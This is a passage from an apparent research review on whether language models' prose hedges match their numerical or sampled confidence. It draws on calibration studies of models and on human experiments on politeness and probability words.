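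This effect is usually too small to be the main explanation for prose-only hedging. A few hundredths of ECE cannot account for the gap between "possibly" and 0.97 on most questions. The effect matters more in studies that look for small changes in confidence or compare models with similar scores.

### Numbers, rounding and response scales

A model also produces a stated number as tokens, and it uses very few of the available numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases, and 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85% of those answers were right.

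Many people would also round to the nearest five, and doing so need not cause a serious error. But models kept giving round numbers even when the scale made them awkward. On a scale from 3 to 38, only seven of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, yet multiples of five made up between 58% and 68% of the replies. The smallest of the six main models, Qwen3-30B, gave a number clearly outside the permitted range in 21% of cases.

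Dai and Wang found a similar habit when they raised the bottom of the scale. A model with a confidence of 0.95 should write 95 on a scale from 0 to 100, but 98 on a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 means no confidence. If it writes 95 both times, the researcher reads 0.95 from the first scale and 0.875 from the second. The models' replies stayed near the top of the new range instead of spreading over it, and they separated right from wrong answers less well.

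A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than the usual one for all the models, judging by a ratio from psychology that is meant to show how much of the available information about errors reaches the confidence ratings. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dai and Wang calculated both the numerator and the denominator from confidence scores, so the ratio is a less independent check than it would be with a separate measure of task performance. The scale's 21 steps correspond to the multiples of five on a scale from 0 to 100, which suggests that the models lose little when they cannot use the numbers in between.

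The digits that a model does not write can still carry information. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, a study from Amazon, had Qwen3-32B classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. Its stated confidence took only eight distinct values, and more than half were exactly 95%. The researchers then replaced each digit with its average, weighted by the model's token probabilities:

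$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens digit}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units digit}=d).$$

Suppose the model writes 95, with probabilities of 0.8 for 9 and 0.2 for 8 as the tens digit, and 0.7 for 5 and 0.3 for 0 as the units digit. Weighted by probability, the tens contribute 88 and the units 3.5, so the score is 91.5. Another reply of "95" with different probabilities would get a different score. The method works only if each digit is a separate token, and it treats the two digits as independent, although the probabilities for the second depend on the first.

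On the film reviews, the number of distinct scores rose from 8 to 630. To reach 98% accuracy, a user had to discard 39.7% of the classifications with the plain numbers, because no cutoff was available between two common values, but only 28.1% with the weighted numbers. Over four datasets, however, average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE fell only from 0.235 to 0.234. If rounding were the main reason that stated confidence is too high, undoing it should have lowered ECE much more.

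A model can also appear to hedge only in prose because its confidence numbers cluster near the top of the scale. If it states 95 for almost everything, nearly every hedged answer will come with a high number, whatever the hedge means. A researcher has to check whether the numbers are lower for hedged answers than for plain ones before drawing conclusions from the conflict.

### Five small models and three ways to ask

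The audit by Ghosh and colleagues shows how a ceiling of this kind, combined with a cutoff, can make a model seem needlessly cautious. They registered their hypotheses and pass marks before running the tests, so they could not choose a favorable analysis afterwards. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six sets of 500 questions, three on facts and three on mathematical reasoning.

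The rank correlations between the three formats (a number, a label, and a decision to answer or pass) ranged only from −0.07 to 0.25. The negative correlation was between the number and the decision, with an interval of −0.111 to −0.030, so higher numbers went with slightly more passing. But because most of the numbers were 90 or above, this result depends mainly on differences between values such as 90, 95 and 100.

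Larger models show some of the same behavior. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) compared labels, numbers and option probabilities in four models, including GPT-4o and a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and found that the three measures were only partly correlated. On one dataset, Gemma 4 31B gave its confidence as 100 more than 98% of the time.

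The 0.5 cutoff explains most of the imbalance between the 90 cases of "excessive hedging" and the 9 cases of the reverse, which Ghosh and colleagues called "performative certainty". The researchers obtained the stated confidence for this count by converting the labels into probabilities and rescaling them to match accuracy on each set of questions. The rescaled scores crossed the cutoff in only one combination of model and question set, so "performative certainty" was impossible in all the others.

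For example, a hypothetical model answers 35% of a set of questions correctly, and its rescaled stated scores all lie between 0.30 and 0.40. On one question, its stated score is 0.35 and its sampling agreement is 0.60. These differ by 0.25 and fall on opposite sides of 0.5, so the question counts as excessive hedging. On another question, the stated score is 0.40 and the sampling agreement is 0.05. The difference is larger, at 0.35, and in the opposite direction, but both scores are below 0.5, so the two measures count as agreeing.

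The imbalance disappears without the cutoff. All 90 cases of excessive hedging came from two combinations of model and question set, and all nine cases of performative certainty came from one. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the pattern did not repeat across combinations.

Choosing one of the five labels also differs from writing free prose, because the model must answer a direct question about its confidence. In an ordinary reply, it can leave its confidence unmentioned or write "possibly" for the sake of tone. The audit measures hedging as a low score on this short scale, so even a real excess of low scores would not show that models hedge too much in conversation.

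### Rating the alternatives as well

So far each model has rated one answer at a time, so it could give high confidence to several answers that cannot all be true. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that has little information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan. It might give 60% to a birth year of 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to 1990. They suggest that merely having a claim in the prompt makes the model treat it as more credible, especially when the model has little information about the subject.

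Their remedy uses this incoherence to correct the score. The model first produces an answer and several alternatives. It then rates each one in a separate request, and the researchers divide the confidence in the main answer by the total:

$$c_{\text{norm}}(x_0) = \frac{c(x_0)}{\max\left(1,\; c(x_0) + \sum_i w_i\,c(x_i)\right)}.$$

Here *x*₀ is the main answer and the *x*ᵢ are the alternatives. The weights *w*ᵢ come from a smaller language model that predicts whether one statement implies or contradicts another. An alternative gets a low weight if it repeats another alternative or is compatible with the main answer. The maximum in the denominator prevents the method from raising a score when the alternatives are poor.

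Suppose a model gives 0.9 to "wren", 0.6 to "dunnock" and 0.3 to "treecreeper", and all the weights are 1. Dividing by the total of 1.8 lowers the confidence in "wren" to 0.5, which makes "It is possibly a wren" a fair description. Compared with the original 0.9, the same sentence would have looked like an unnecessary hedge. The 0.9 was too high because the model scored "wren" without comparing it with any other bird. In the earlier example of a short list, the figure was too high because the list left out likely answers.

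In a test on 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's confidence score was the probability that it answered "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Normalizing this score lowered ECE from 0.240 to 0.171 and raised AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853. On harder factual questions, ECE for GPT-4.1 fell from 0.547 to 0.164, and AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.729. A method that can only lower scores will often reduce the ECE of an overconfident model. The higher AUROC is more informative, because it shows that the totals helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

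Wang and Stengel-Eskin then averaged the normalized score with sampling agreement and called the result DINCo. It reached an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.879 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.089 and 0.786 for GPT-4.1. On the trivia questions, sampling alone did not match DINCo even with 100 samples. One reason for combining the two scores is that generating and judging can favor different answers. Among ten candidates for each trivia question, the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to write was also the one it rated highest in only 592 of 1,000 cases.

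The result depends on identifying real alternatives. When the researchers removed the weights, ECE for the normalized score rose to 0.358, worse than with no normalization, because paraphrases of the right answer counted as competing answers. Access to token probabilities also mattered. When GPT-4.1 had to list its own alternatives and state its confidence in numbers, the normalized score had an AUROC of only 0.607. The plain probability of the whole answer, with an AUROC of 0.800, ranked GPT-4.1's answers slightly better than DINCo did.

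The correction also assumes that a model inflates its confidence in rival claims by about the same factor. If a model is more suggestible about a familiar name than an obscure one, dividing by the total will not recover its underlying confidence. The normalized score predicts errors better on these tests, but that does not show that it measures the model's underlying confidence.

### More reasoning before the number

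Formats may also differ in how much the model reasons before it reports its confidence. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied this directly with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before its answer. They lengthened the reasoning by adding "Wait," whenever the model would have stopped early, and shortened it by cutting it off. The model then gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

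On 270 questions, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence was 0.56 without reasoning, which is close to chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, it rose to 0.80. Average confidence stayed at about 95% for correct answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. Accuracy also rose from 41% to 63%, so part of the change could have come from the model giving different answers.

The 126 factual questions make that explanation less likely. With about 200 tokens of reasoning, accuracy hardly changed (0.51 to 0.53), but AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Semantic entropy from ten short samples, which used a similar number of tokens, reached 0.89. In one illustration, the model's reasoning first gives Cambridge as Charles Babbage's birthplace, then mentions London, and the model answers "Cambridge" with 80% confidence. The reasoning produced a rival answer before the model stated its confidence, much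 as repeated sampling would.

Podolak and Verma also gave the reasoning to a separate model, which had to predict the final answer and the confidence. Its predictions were about as reliable as the original model's own confidence. This shows that the text contains enough information to recover the confidence, but the original model may also use information that it did not write down. Podolak and Verma therefore go beyond the evidence when they conclude that the model has no hidden estimate to report and that its stated confidence summarises the alternatives it has written out. An AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without reasoning is better than chance, and the experiments by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found an evaluation of the answer stored inside a different model.

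Prose and numbers can also differ in when the model expresses its confidence. In "It is possibly a wren", the hedge comes before the name of the bird. When asked for a number, the model usually has to name the bird first, and it may reason at length before doing so. The hedge could then reflect an early judgment and the number a later one, even if both are sincere. A fair comparison would give the model the same reasoning before the prose reply and before the number. Podolak and Verma did not compare their numbers with hedged prose, and they tested only one model.

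### How far the results apply

These format effects are large enough to mimic prose-only hedging. Changing the prompt moved average token confidence by more than half the scale, and the usual 0 to 100 range for stated confidence led some models to state 95 or 100 on most questions. But none of the experiments started with a hedge in a model's ordinary reply and then traced the conflicting score to its format, so they cannot show how many real cases have this cause. Some format effects also go in the opposite direction, such as the low token scores in the bare context, which would make many hedges look too confident.

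Most of the detailed measurements come from small open models, partly because companies seldom release the token probabilities of their best models. The evidence from newer closed models is mostly about stated numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) asked 15 configurations, including gpt-6.1-sol and claude-sonnet-5.5, for the probability that statements about everyday scenes were true. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of answers at the extremes of the scale in every configuration, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. Part of this reduction is arithmetic, because a weighted average reaches 100% only if every estimate with any weight is 100%. The results still show that a single number stated by a recent model depends on how the user asks for it, but they do not show whether the same model's use of "possibly" also depends on the request.

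## Human experiments on hedges, numbers and politeness

People sometimes say "possibly" about things they are sure of. If they do this often, a model could have learned the habit from their writing, and post-training would not be needed to explain why it hedges in prose while giving a high probability. Psychologists and linguists usually attribute such hedges to politeness. Their experiments give some idea of how common polite hedges are, how far they depart from what the speaker believes, and when people use them.

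### Face and the uses of "possibly"

The sociologist Erving Goffman used "face" to mean the public self-image that people try to keep up in front of others. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built their politeness theory, first published in 1978, on this idea. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005), in *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face*, describe positive face as the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face as the wish to be free from imposition. A criticism threatens the hearer's positive face and a demand threatens the negative one, so Brown and Levinson call both face-threatening acts. A speaker can soften such a remark with a word of doubt, as in "you're possibly wrong here", without doubting it.

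Speakers may also choose their words to protect their own face. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, give the example of a doctor who thinks a patient is likely to develop cancer. A doctor who only wants to inform the patient says "likely". One who wants to break the news gently may say "possible", and one who fears looking foolish if the patient stays healthy may say "quite possible". Fear of blame can also lead to stronger wording. A doctor who would be more embarrassed by missing a cancer than by a false alarm may say "very likely".

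"Possibly" can therefore report doubt, soften bad news for the hearer, or protect the speaker from blame. Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), cite a count by Youmans in which American English speakers used 787 probability terms per 20,000 words. Youmans judged that 39% of these terms served to manage face rather than express likelihood. The experiments matter because a count like this depends on the analyst's reading of each remark.

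### What hearers take the word to mean

In their 2005 experiment, Bonnefon and Villejoubert gave 112 students in Leeds eight remarks by imaginary speakers. Four were neutral, such as a forecast of a snowstorm in Scotland, and four were criticisms or impositions, such as telling someone that their bad breath makes people uncomfortable. Each student saw either "possibly" or "probably" in all eight remarks. For each remark, students rated ten probabilities, from 10% to 100%, by how well each matched what the speaker might have in mind. The peak is the probability with the highest rating.

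For "possibly", the median peak was 0.55 in neutral remarks and 0.74 in face-threatening ones. For "probably", it rose from 0.66 to 0.85. Bonnefon and Villejoubert had also made the stronger prediction that ratings for face-threatening remarks would keep rising all the way to 100%, but the ratings did not, so a polite "possibly" still conveyed some doubt.

Politeness may not account for the whole rise. The neutral remarks were all uncertain predictions, about wages, snow, rugby and a future job, whereas a friend who mentions bad breath has presumably smelled it. Hearers could have given the face-threatening remarks higher probabilities just because the speaker was in a better position to know.

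The 2006 study avoided most of this problem by keeping the speaker and the sentence the same. Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked adults in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and separately to imagine the same sentence about deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. Participants rated the ten probabilities for each condition and then said whether the doctor had used the word out of uncertainty or tact. The analysis covered the 810 people who thought deafness was the worse news and left out 131 who thought insomnia was. The table gives the average peak in each group.

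| Reading of "possibly" | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor is unsure | 0.57 (669 people) | 0.55 (324 people) |
| The doctor is being tactful | 0.71 (141 people) | 0.74 (486 people) |
| Everyone | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Within each row the two illnesses have similar peaks. What changes is how many people are in each row, since 60% thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness and only 17% thought so about insomnia. Combining the insomnia peaks with the deafness proportions gives

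$$0.40 \times 0.57 + 0.60 \times 0.71 \approx 0.65,$$

which covers most of the distance from 0.59 to 0.67. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure both times gave the two illnesses almost the same probability, 0.57 and 0.56.

This fits the politeness account well, but participants gave their probabilities before they explained the doctor's wording. Someone who had already decided that the doctor thought deafness very likely would need to explain the weak word "possibly", and tact is an obvious explanation. The belief about tact may therefore have followed from the high probability instead of causing it.

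Both studies also tested only hearers. They show that people suspect a polite speaker who says "possibly" of knowing more than the word suggests, but that suspicion could be wrong.

### Speakers choosing from a list

To test speakers, Sirota and Juanchich asked 132 Americans to imagine one friend who has just bought a used car and another who has put all their savings into shares. In each case the participant believes there is a 50% probability of bad news (the car will break down, the shares will lose value) and the friend asks for an opinion. Participants answered with one of seven phrases, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", with "evenly probable" in the middle. They then chose the one aim that best described what they had been trying to do.

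In 110 of the 264 answers (about 42%), the aim was to be tactful or to be cautious in case of error. In 136, it was to report the probability they had in mind, and in the remaining 18 it was something else. The table combines the two scenarios.

| Aim | Answers | Phrase below 50% | "Evenly probable" | Phrase above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the probability | 136 | 10% | 56% | 35% |
| Be tactful | 69 | 39% | 29% | 32% |
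| Be cautious in case of error | 41 | 44% | 20% | 37% |

Speakers who wanted to save face understated the risk about four times as often as those who wanted to report it. Roughly a third of the answers overstated the risk whichever aim the speaker had, so politeness cannot explain most of the overstatement. Overall, more answers were too high (84) than too low (58).

Sirota and Juanchich also asked each participant what percentage each phrase stood for. By the participants' own translations, speakers who aimed to report the probability conveyed 57% on average, tactful speakers about 7 points less, and cautious speakers about 12 points less. The tactful group's average was almost exactly right because its understatements and overstatements cancelled out.

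Sirota and Juanchich asked participants about their aims after they had chosen a phrase, so that the question could not influence the choice. However, participants could then reinterpret their choice in hindsight. Someone who had picked a low phrase carelessly might explain it as tact.

The experiment is also only indirect evidence about hedging by confident speakers, because every speaker had a real doubt to report. People understated a 50% risk as something like 40%. The experiment didn't test whether they would call a near-certainty "possible", which was not among the seven phrases.

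Hearers seem to expect more face-saving than speakers admit to. Sirota and Juanchich compared their results with an earlier study of similar scenarios, in which hearers thought that speakers giving bad news were mainly protecting themselves. Speakers in their own study said they were mainly trying to inform. The difference may arise because the speakers in the earlier study were experts, or because people describe their own motives too favorably. But if hearers do overestimate face-saving, they will sometimes dismiss a hedge that expresses real doubt.

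### Writers using their own words

Speakers who must choose from a list of probability phrases can be tactful only by picking a phrase for a lower probability. In ordinary conversation they could also apologise, change the subject or drop a hint, so Holtgraves and Perdew (2016) let people write freely. In one scenario, the participant thinks that a friend is failing at university because of too much drinking and partying, and has to say so either to the friend or to someone else. Holtgraves and Perdew expected participants to use more words of doubt with the friend, but participants used such words too rarely for a reliable analysis. Instead, they were less direct with the friend. Clelland (2022), in *Understanding how pragmatic factors influence ambiguity in the production and comprehension of health information*, quotes "Well I'd be failing too if I partied that often" as an example of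 this indirect style.

Holtgraves and Perdew suspected that hedges would be more common in formal settings. Clelland and Haigh (2023) tested this with medical letters in *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news*, registering their predictions before collecting data. Each of 200 participants, none of them health professionals, played a specialist writing a letter about a diagnosis such as Alzheimer's disease or pancreatic cancer. To vary the specialist's certainty, the instructions described the disease as hard to diagnose and added either "so you are uncertain" or "but you are certain". The letter was addressed to either the patient or the patient's family doctor. Bad news threatens the patient's face far more than the doctor's.

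Coders then counted hedges, such as "possibly", "might" and "likely". They also counted what linguists call dispreferred markers, expressions such as "unfortunately" and "I'm sorry" that warn of bad news or acknowledge it.

- Uncertain writers used an average of 5.58 hedges per letter, and certain writers used 2.97.
- Letters to patients had slightly more hedges than letters to doctors, but the difference was small and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.080).
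- Letters to patients had 1.24 dispreferred markers on average, against 0.43 in letters to doctors. They were also longer, at 101 words against 80.
- Uncertain writers spent about nine minutes on a letter to a patient and seven on a letter to a doctor. Certain writers took about the same time for both.

Writers' hedging varied with how certain they were, while the reader's feelings affected how much they apologized. We would expect the reverse if "possibly" were mainly a courtesy. Clelland and Haigh planned their sample to detect medium-sized effects, so politeness may have a small effect on hedging, but it would be much smaller than the effect of certainty.

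Writers who were told they were certain still used about three hedges per letter, the closest any of these experiments comes to prose-only hedging in people. Some of these writers may have kept a little doubt, because the instructions said "You think that" the patient has the disease before saying that the writer was certain. The count also covers the whole letter, so some hedges could be about symptoms or treatment. Hedges were not clearly rarer in letters to doctors, as they should have been if they were meant to spare the patient. Participants may instead have hedged because they thought a specialist's letter should sound that way. A language model could easily copy this genre habit, which would have little to do with protecting anyone's face.

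A second group of 200 people each read one letter and rated it from 0 to 100. They put the probability of the disease at 70 on average when the writer was certain and at 63 when the writer was uncertain. So the letters conveyed the writers' doubt, but people who read the certain writers' letters were much less confident than those writers were supposed to be. Whether a letter was for a patient or a doctor made no significant difference to any rating, including politeness. Letters with more hedges seemed more polite but less certain, so someone who adds "possibly" for courtesy risks lowering the reader's estimate.

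Writers can also weaken a claim without using a probability word. In a later experiment in the same thesis, Clelland found that people used quantifiers such as "some" and "many" to play down threatening health information. Counting only words like "possibly" would miss this softening, in people or in models.

Taken together, the studies of speakers also show a format effect. People who had to choose a probability phrase understated the risk to be tactful, while people who wrote freely mostly didn't change the probability and were tactful in other ways. The first result therefore doesn't show that people habitually hedge what they believe.

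### The same uncertainty in words and in numbers

Words and numbers would sometimes conflict even if nobody were polite, because the words are vague. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) draws on studies in which people used or understood "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Part of this range comes from differences between people, but *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2022) reports that for some individual physicians the word covered 63 percentage points.

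So "possibly X" does not clearly conflict with the score of 0.82 from the earlier short-list example. A score of 0.97 is outside the range, so the vagueness of "possibly" would not explain it alone. The 42% average is also a poor estimate of what a particular speaker means. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people differ from one another in how they use these words but are usually consistent in their own use, so a fair comparison has to use the speaker's own scale.

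Erev and Cohen (1990), in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, describe the preference paradox, in which most speakers would rather give a probability in words but most hearers would rather receive a number. Dhami and Mandel add that people tend to use words when they lack knowledge and numbers when they are describing variation in outcomes, such as the results of repeated draws. Doubt about the answer to a trivia question comes from a lack of knowledge, so a person would naturally express it in words, even with no wish to be polite.

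Words also protect speakers who turn out to be wrong, since a vague forecast is harder to hold against them. But speakers do not always become vaguer as the news gets worse. Dhami and Mandel cite a study in which physicians' preference for words over numbers was weaker for severe side effects than for mild ones. Precision seems to have mattered more to them than softening bad news when a decision depended on the information.

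Hearers also misjudge risks described in words. In another study that Dhami and Mandel describe, people who received risks in words alone overestimated low chances, such as 2 in 100, and underestimated high ones, such as 85 in 100, compared with people who also saw the numbers. Researchers often use hearers' judgments to translate hedges into probabilities. If those judgments are too close to the middle, a strong phrase such as "very likely" will get too low a value, and speakers who use it correctly will seem to hedge more than they do.

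Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) avoided the problem of translation by asking people who answered in words to first choose a small vocabulary of probability phrases and give each phrase a value on their own scale. They compared these answers with ordinary numerical ones under three payment systems. Their main measure was the probability score, which penalises the squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. The scores were virtually identical in the two formats.

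The remaining differences are the opposite of what prose-only hedging would produce. People were more overconfident in words than in numbers, and they used the middle of the scale more often when they answered in numbers. If people generally sounded less sure in words than they are, their verbal answers should have been less overconfident. The result therefore suggests that putting a probability into words does not by itself make people more cautious. However, the participants had thought about what each phrase meant before using it, and they were not talking to a friend or patient whose feelings they might want to spare. We can infer little from the result about conversation, where a hearer's feelings or a speaker's reputation may be at stake.

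### What a model could inherit

People wrote a base model's training text under these norms, so it contains many hedges that do not report doubt. Suppose that Youmans's figure of 39% held for "possibly" in a model's training text. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that writers were right 50% of the time when they used the word to report doubt and 95% of the time when they used it to save face. The claims they marked with "possibly" would then be right

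$$0.61 \times 0.50 + 0.39 \times 0.95 \approx 0.68$$

of the time. A model that learned the word from this text could attach it to claims it gave an average probability of 0.68, and a researcher who read "possibly" as 0.50 would see needless caution that no post-training had caused.

But a base model can also learn when people hedge, because its predictions depend on the context. Politeness theory predicts more hedging when the news is unwelcome, when the remark is a criticism or a demand, and when the hearer has higher status, such as a manager or a teacher. Ulmer and colleagues report that chat models also expressed uncertainty more often when playing a citizen answering a monarch. None of these conditions applies when someone asks which small brown bird is in the garden and the answer is a wren, so a model that had learned the human norms well would have no reason to add "possibly" out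 of politeness.

The effect sizes support the same conclusion. Sirota and Juanchich's speakers conveyed a probability 7 to 12 points lower when they were saving face. The neutral "possibly" in the Leeds experiment peaked at 0.55, 42 points below the 0.97 in the wren example. The comparison is rough because Sirota and Juanchich's speakers started from 50% rather than near-certainty, but the effect of ordinary politeness would have to be several times larger in a model than in those speakers to explain the gap.

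A better explanation for hedges on neutral questions is that they protect the speaker from blame, since even a wrong answer about a bird can be embarrassing. Research that Ulmer and colleagues summarise suggests that confident speakers persuade people at first but lose credibility when they prove wrong, while trust in speakers who hedge holds up better.

How far this motive reaches depends on the costs. Let *p* be the speaker's probability of being right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain wrong answer costs the speaker 10 units of reputation, a hedged wrong answer costs 4, and a hedged right answer costs 1 because it sounds unsure. Hedging is then the cheaper choice if

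$$4(1-p) + p < 10(1-p),$$

which means whenever *p* is below about 0.86. If errors cost ten times as much, 100 for a plain one and 40 for a hedged one, the limit rises to about 0.98. A speaker who faced those costs would say "possibly" about nearly everything, including answers with a probability of 0.97.

Such hedges would still carry information. The speaker drops them once *p* is high enough, so plain answers should be right more often than hedged ones. If a model hedges some neutral answers and its plain ones are no more accurate, human tact and self-protection do not explain the hedges well. They could still come from careless imitation of a genre, or from post-training that rewards a cautious tone whatever the question.

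## Studies of the hedges that models write

In the letter-writing experiment, people hedged more when they were uncertain, whoever the letter was for. To test a language model for the same pattern, researchers compare how confident a claim sounds with the model's confidence in it. They usually estimate the model's confidence by sampling its answer to the same question repeatedly. The prose and the samples then have the same range of possible answers, so a short list of poor alternatives cannot create a conflict between them.

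### Scoring a hedge against repeated answers

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced the usual score, which they call faithfulness. They split a reply into *n* claims and give each claim two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim after seeing only the wording. Confidence is the share of 20 new answers that do not contradict the claim. A language model acts as judge for both. The score is one minus the average gap:

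$$\mathrm{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\mathrm{decisiveness}(A_i) - \mathrm{confidence}(A_i)\bigr|$$

Suppose 18 of the 20 new answers agree that the bird is a wren, which gives a confidence of 0.9. "It is possibly a wren", with a decisiveness of 0.5, scores 0.6. "It is a wren", with a decisiveness of 1, scores 0.9. If only two of the 20 agreed, "It is a wren" would score 0.1. A low average can therefore come from either needless hedges or missing ones.

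In short factual answers, models usually hedge too little, which is the opposite of prose-only hedging. Yona and colleagues tested five GPT and Gemini models on factual questions. When the prompt just asked for a short answer, the models wrote no hedges, even when their sampled answers disagreed. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets in *MetaFaith* and again found that replies to plain prompts were almost fully decisive. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test of chatbots by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its replies. The models tested are older than the current ones, and longer replies may contain more hedges.

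Models did hedge when the prompt asked them to, but their hedges matched their confidence poorly. Yona and colleagues averaged the score over ten equal bands of confidence, to allow comparison between models that differ in how often they are confident. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5 on this measure. With prompts that asked for hedges, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on one dataset and GPT-4 reached 0.63, while the other results were between 0.51 and 0.59. In *MetaFaith*, the best of several simple prompts for each dataset gave the 16 models averages between 0.50 and 0.62.

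These numbers are harder to interpret than they look. Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording ignores its confidence, but this is only true if the model always sounds certain. If every claim has the same decisiveness *d*, the adjusted score is

$$1 - \int_0^1 |d - v|\,dv = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}.$$

This is 0.5 for *d* = 1 and 0.75 for *d* = 0.5. A model that put "possibly" in front of every answer would beat all the results above without tracking its confidence.

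The same problem affects the remedy that Liu and colleagues propose. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts that describe the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. On questions about people and works, many of them obscure, these prompts raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. Without the description of the model's sensitivity, the hedging advice raised it to 0.69. Human annotators preferred the new replies in 83% of comparisons with replies to a simpler prompt. The new replies may well be more useful, but a higher score alone doesn't show that the model hedged the answers that needed it, because it may just have hedged more answers.

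A correlation between decisiveness and confidence is a better test, because a constant hedge cannot produce one. Yona and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the two in individual answers, even for some of their best combinations of model and prompt. Errors by the judge may partly explain the weak relationship. Liu and colleagues checked the original scoring method on 300 hedged answers and found that its decisiveness scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings, compared with 0.67 for their own method. They used their method to compare average decisiveness with average confidence across datasets and prompts. The correlation was not significantly different from zero in 14 of the 16 models.

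### Letting the model define its own words

All these scores are based on how a person would read a hedge. A model might write "perhaps" only when it is about 90% sure. Its hedges would then score as needlessly cautious, but anyone who knew the habit could read the word correctly.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility. For each hedge, they collected the sentences in which a model used it on one set of questions and averaged the model's confidence in those sentences. They call the result marker internal confidence (MIC). For a hedge *E* that appears in *S* sentences,

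$$\mathrm{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,:\,E \in s} \mathrm{confidence}(s),$$

where the confidence again comes from agreement with 20 new samples. If "perhaps" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, its MIC is 0.90. What people mean by "perhaps" doesn't enter the calculation. A model with a reliable private vocabulary would give each hedge a stable value, and the values of different hedges would be clearly apart.

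Liu and Cohan calculated these values for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. The table shows some of them for Qwen3-32B, an open model.

| Hedge | Obscure people and works | Spotting false answers | Broad exam questions | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
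| possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The choice of word carries some information. "Possibly" had a lower value than "probably" on all 11 datasets, by 0.15 on average. But the subject mattered much more, since the value of "possibly" ranged from 0.24 to 0.89 across subjects. On school science, "possibly" accompanied claims that agreed with about 86% of the samples, so its use there looks like prose-only hedging. On obscure people and works, its value was 0.50, which is close to what the word suggests.

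The other models varied in the same way. When Liu and Cohan used the average confidence for a hedge to predict the model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset, the typical error was between 0.08 and 0.16. When the average came from a different dataset, the error was larger for every model, ranging from 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

The hedges also had similar values within each dataset. Their standard deviation was between 8% and 29% of their mean, depending on the model. If the mean were 0.80 and the standard deviation were 20% of it, most hedges would have values between about 0.64 and 0.96, which is a narrow range for distinguishing a dozen words. Larger models gave each word a more stable value but did not separate the words better.

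Liu and Cohan ranked each model's hedges by MIC on each dataset and compared the rankings. When they counted the absence of a hedge as one of the words, the average rank correlation was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash, and it fell for nine other models too. Most of the consistency across datasets therefore came from the difference between hedged and plain sentences, so a reader can learn much less from the choice of hedge than from its presence.

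A charitable reading is that hedges are relative. "Possibly" could mark the claims a model is least sure of within a subject, much as "cold" means different temperatures in July and January. The values for Qwen3-32B fit this reading, because the confidence behind its hedges shifts between datasets while "possibly" stays below "probably". In eight of the 13 models, the confidence behind a hedge also correlated at 0.6 or more with accuracy on the dataset. But a relative scale should keep the hedges in order, and in most models the order was weak.

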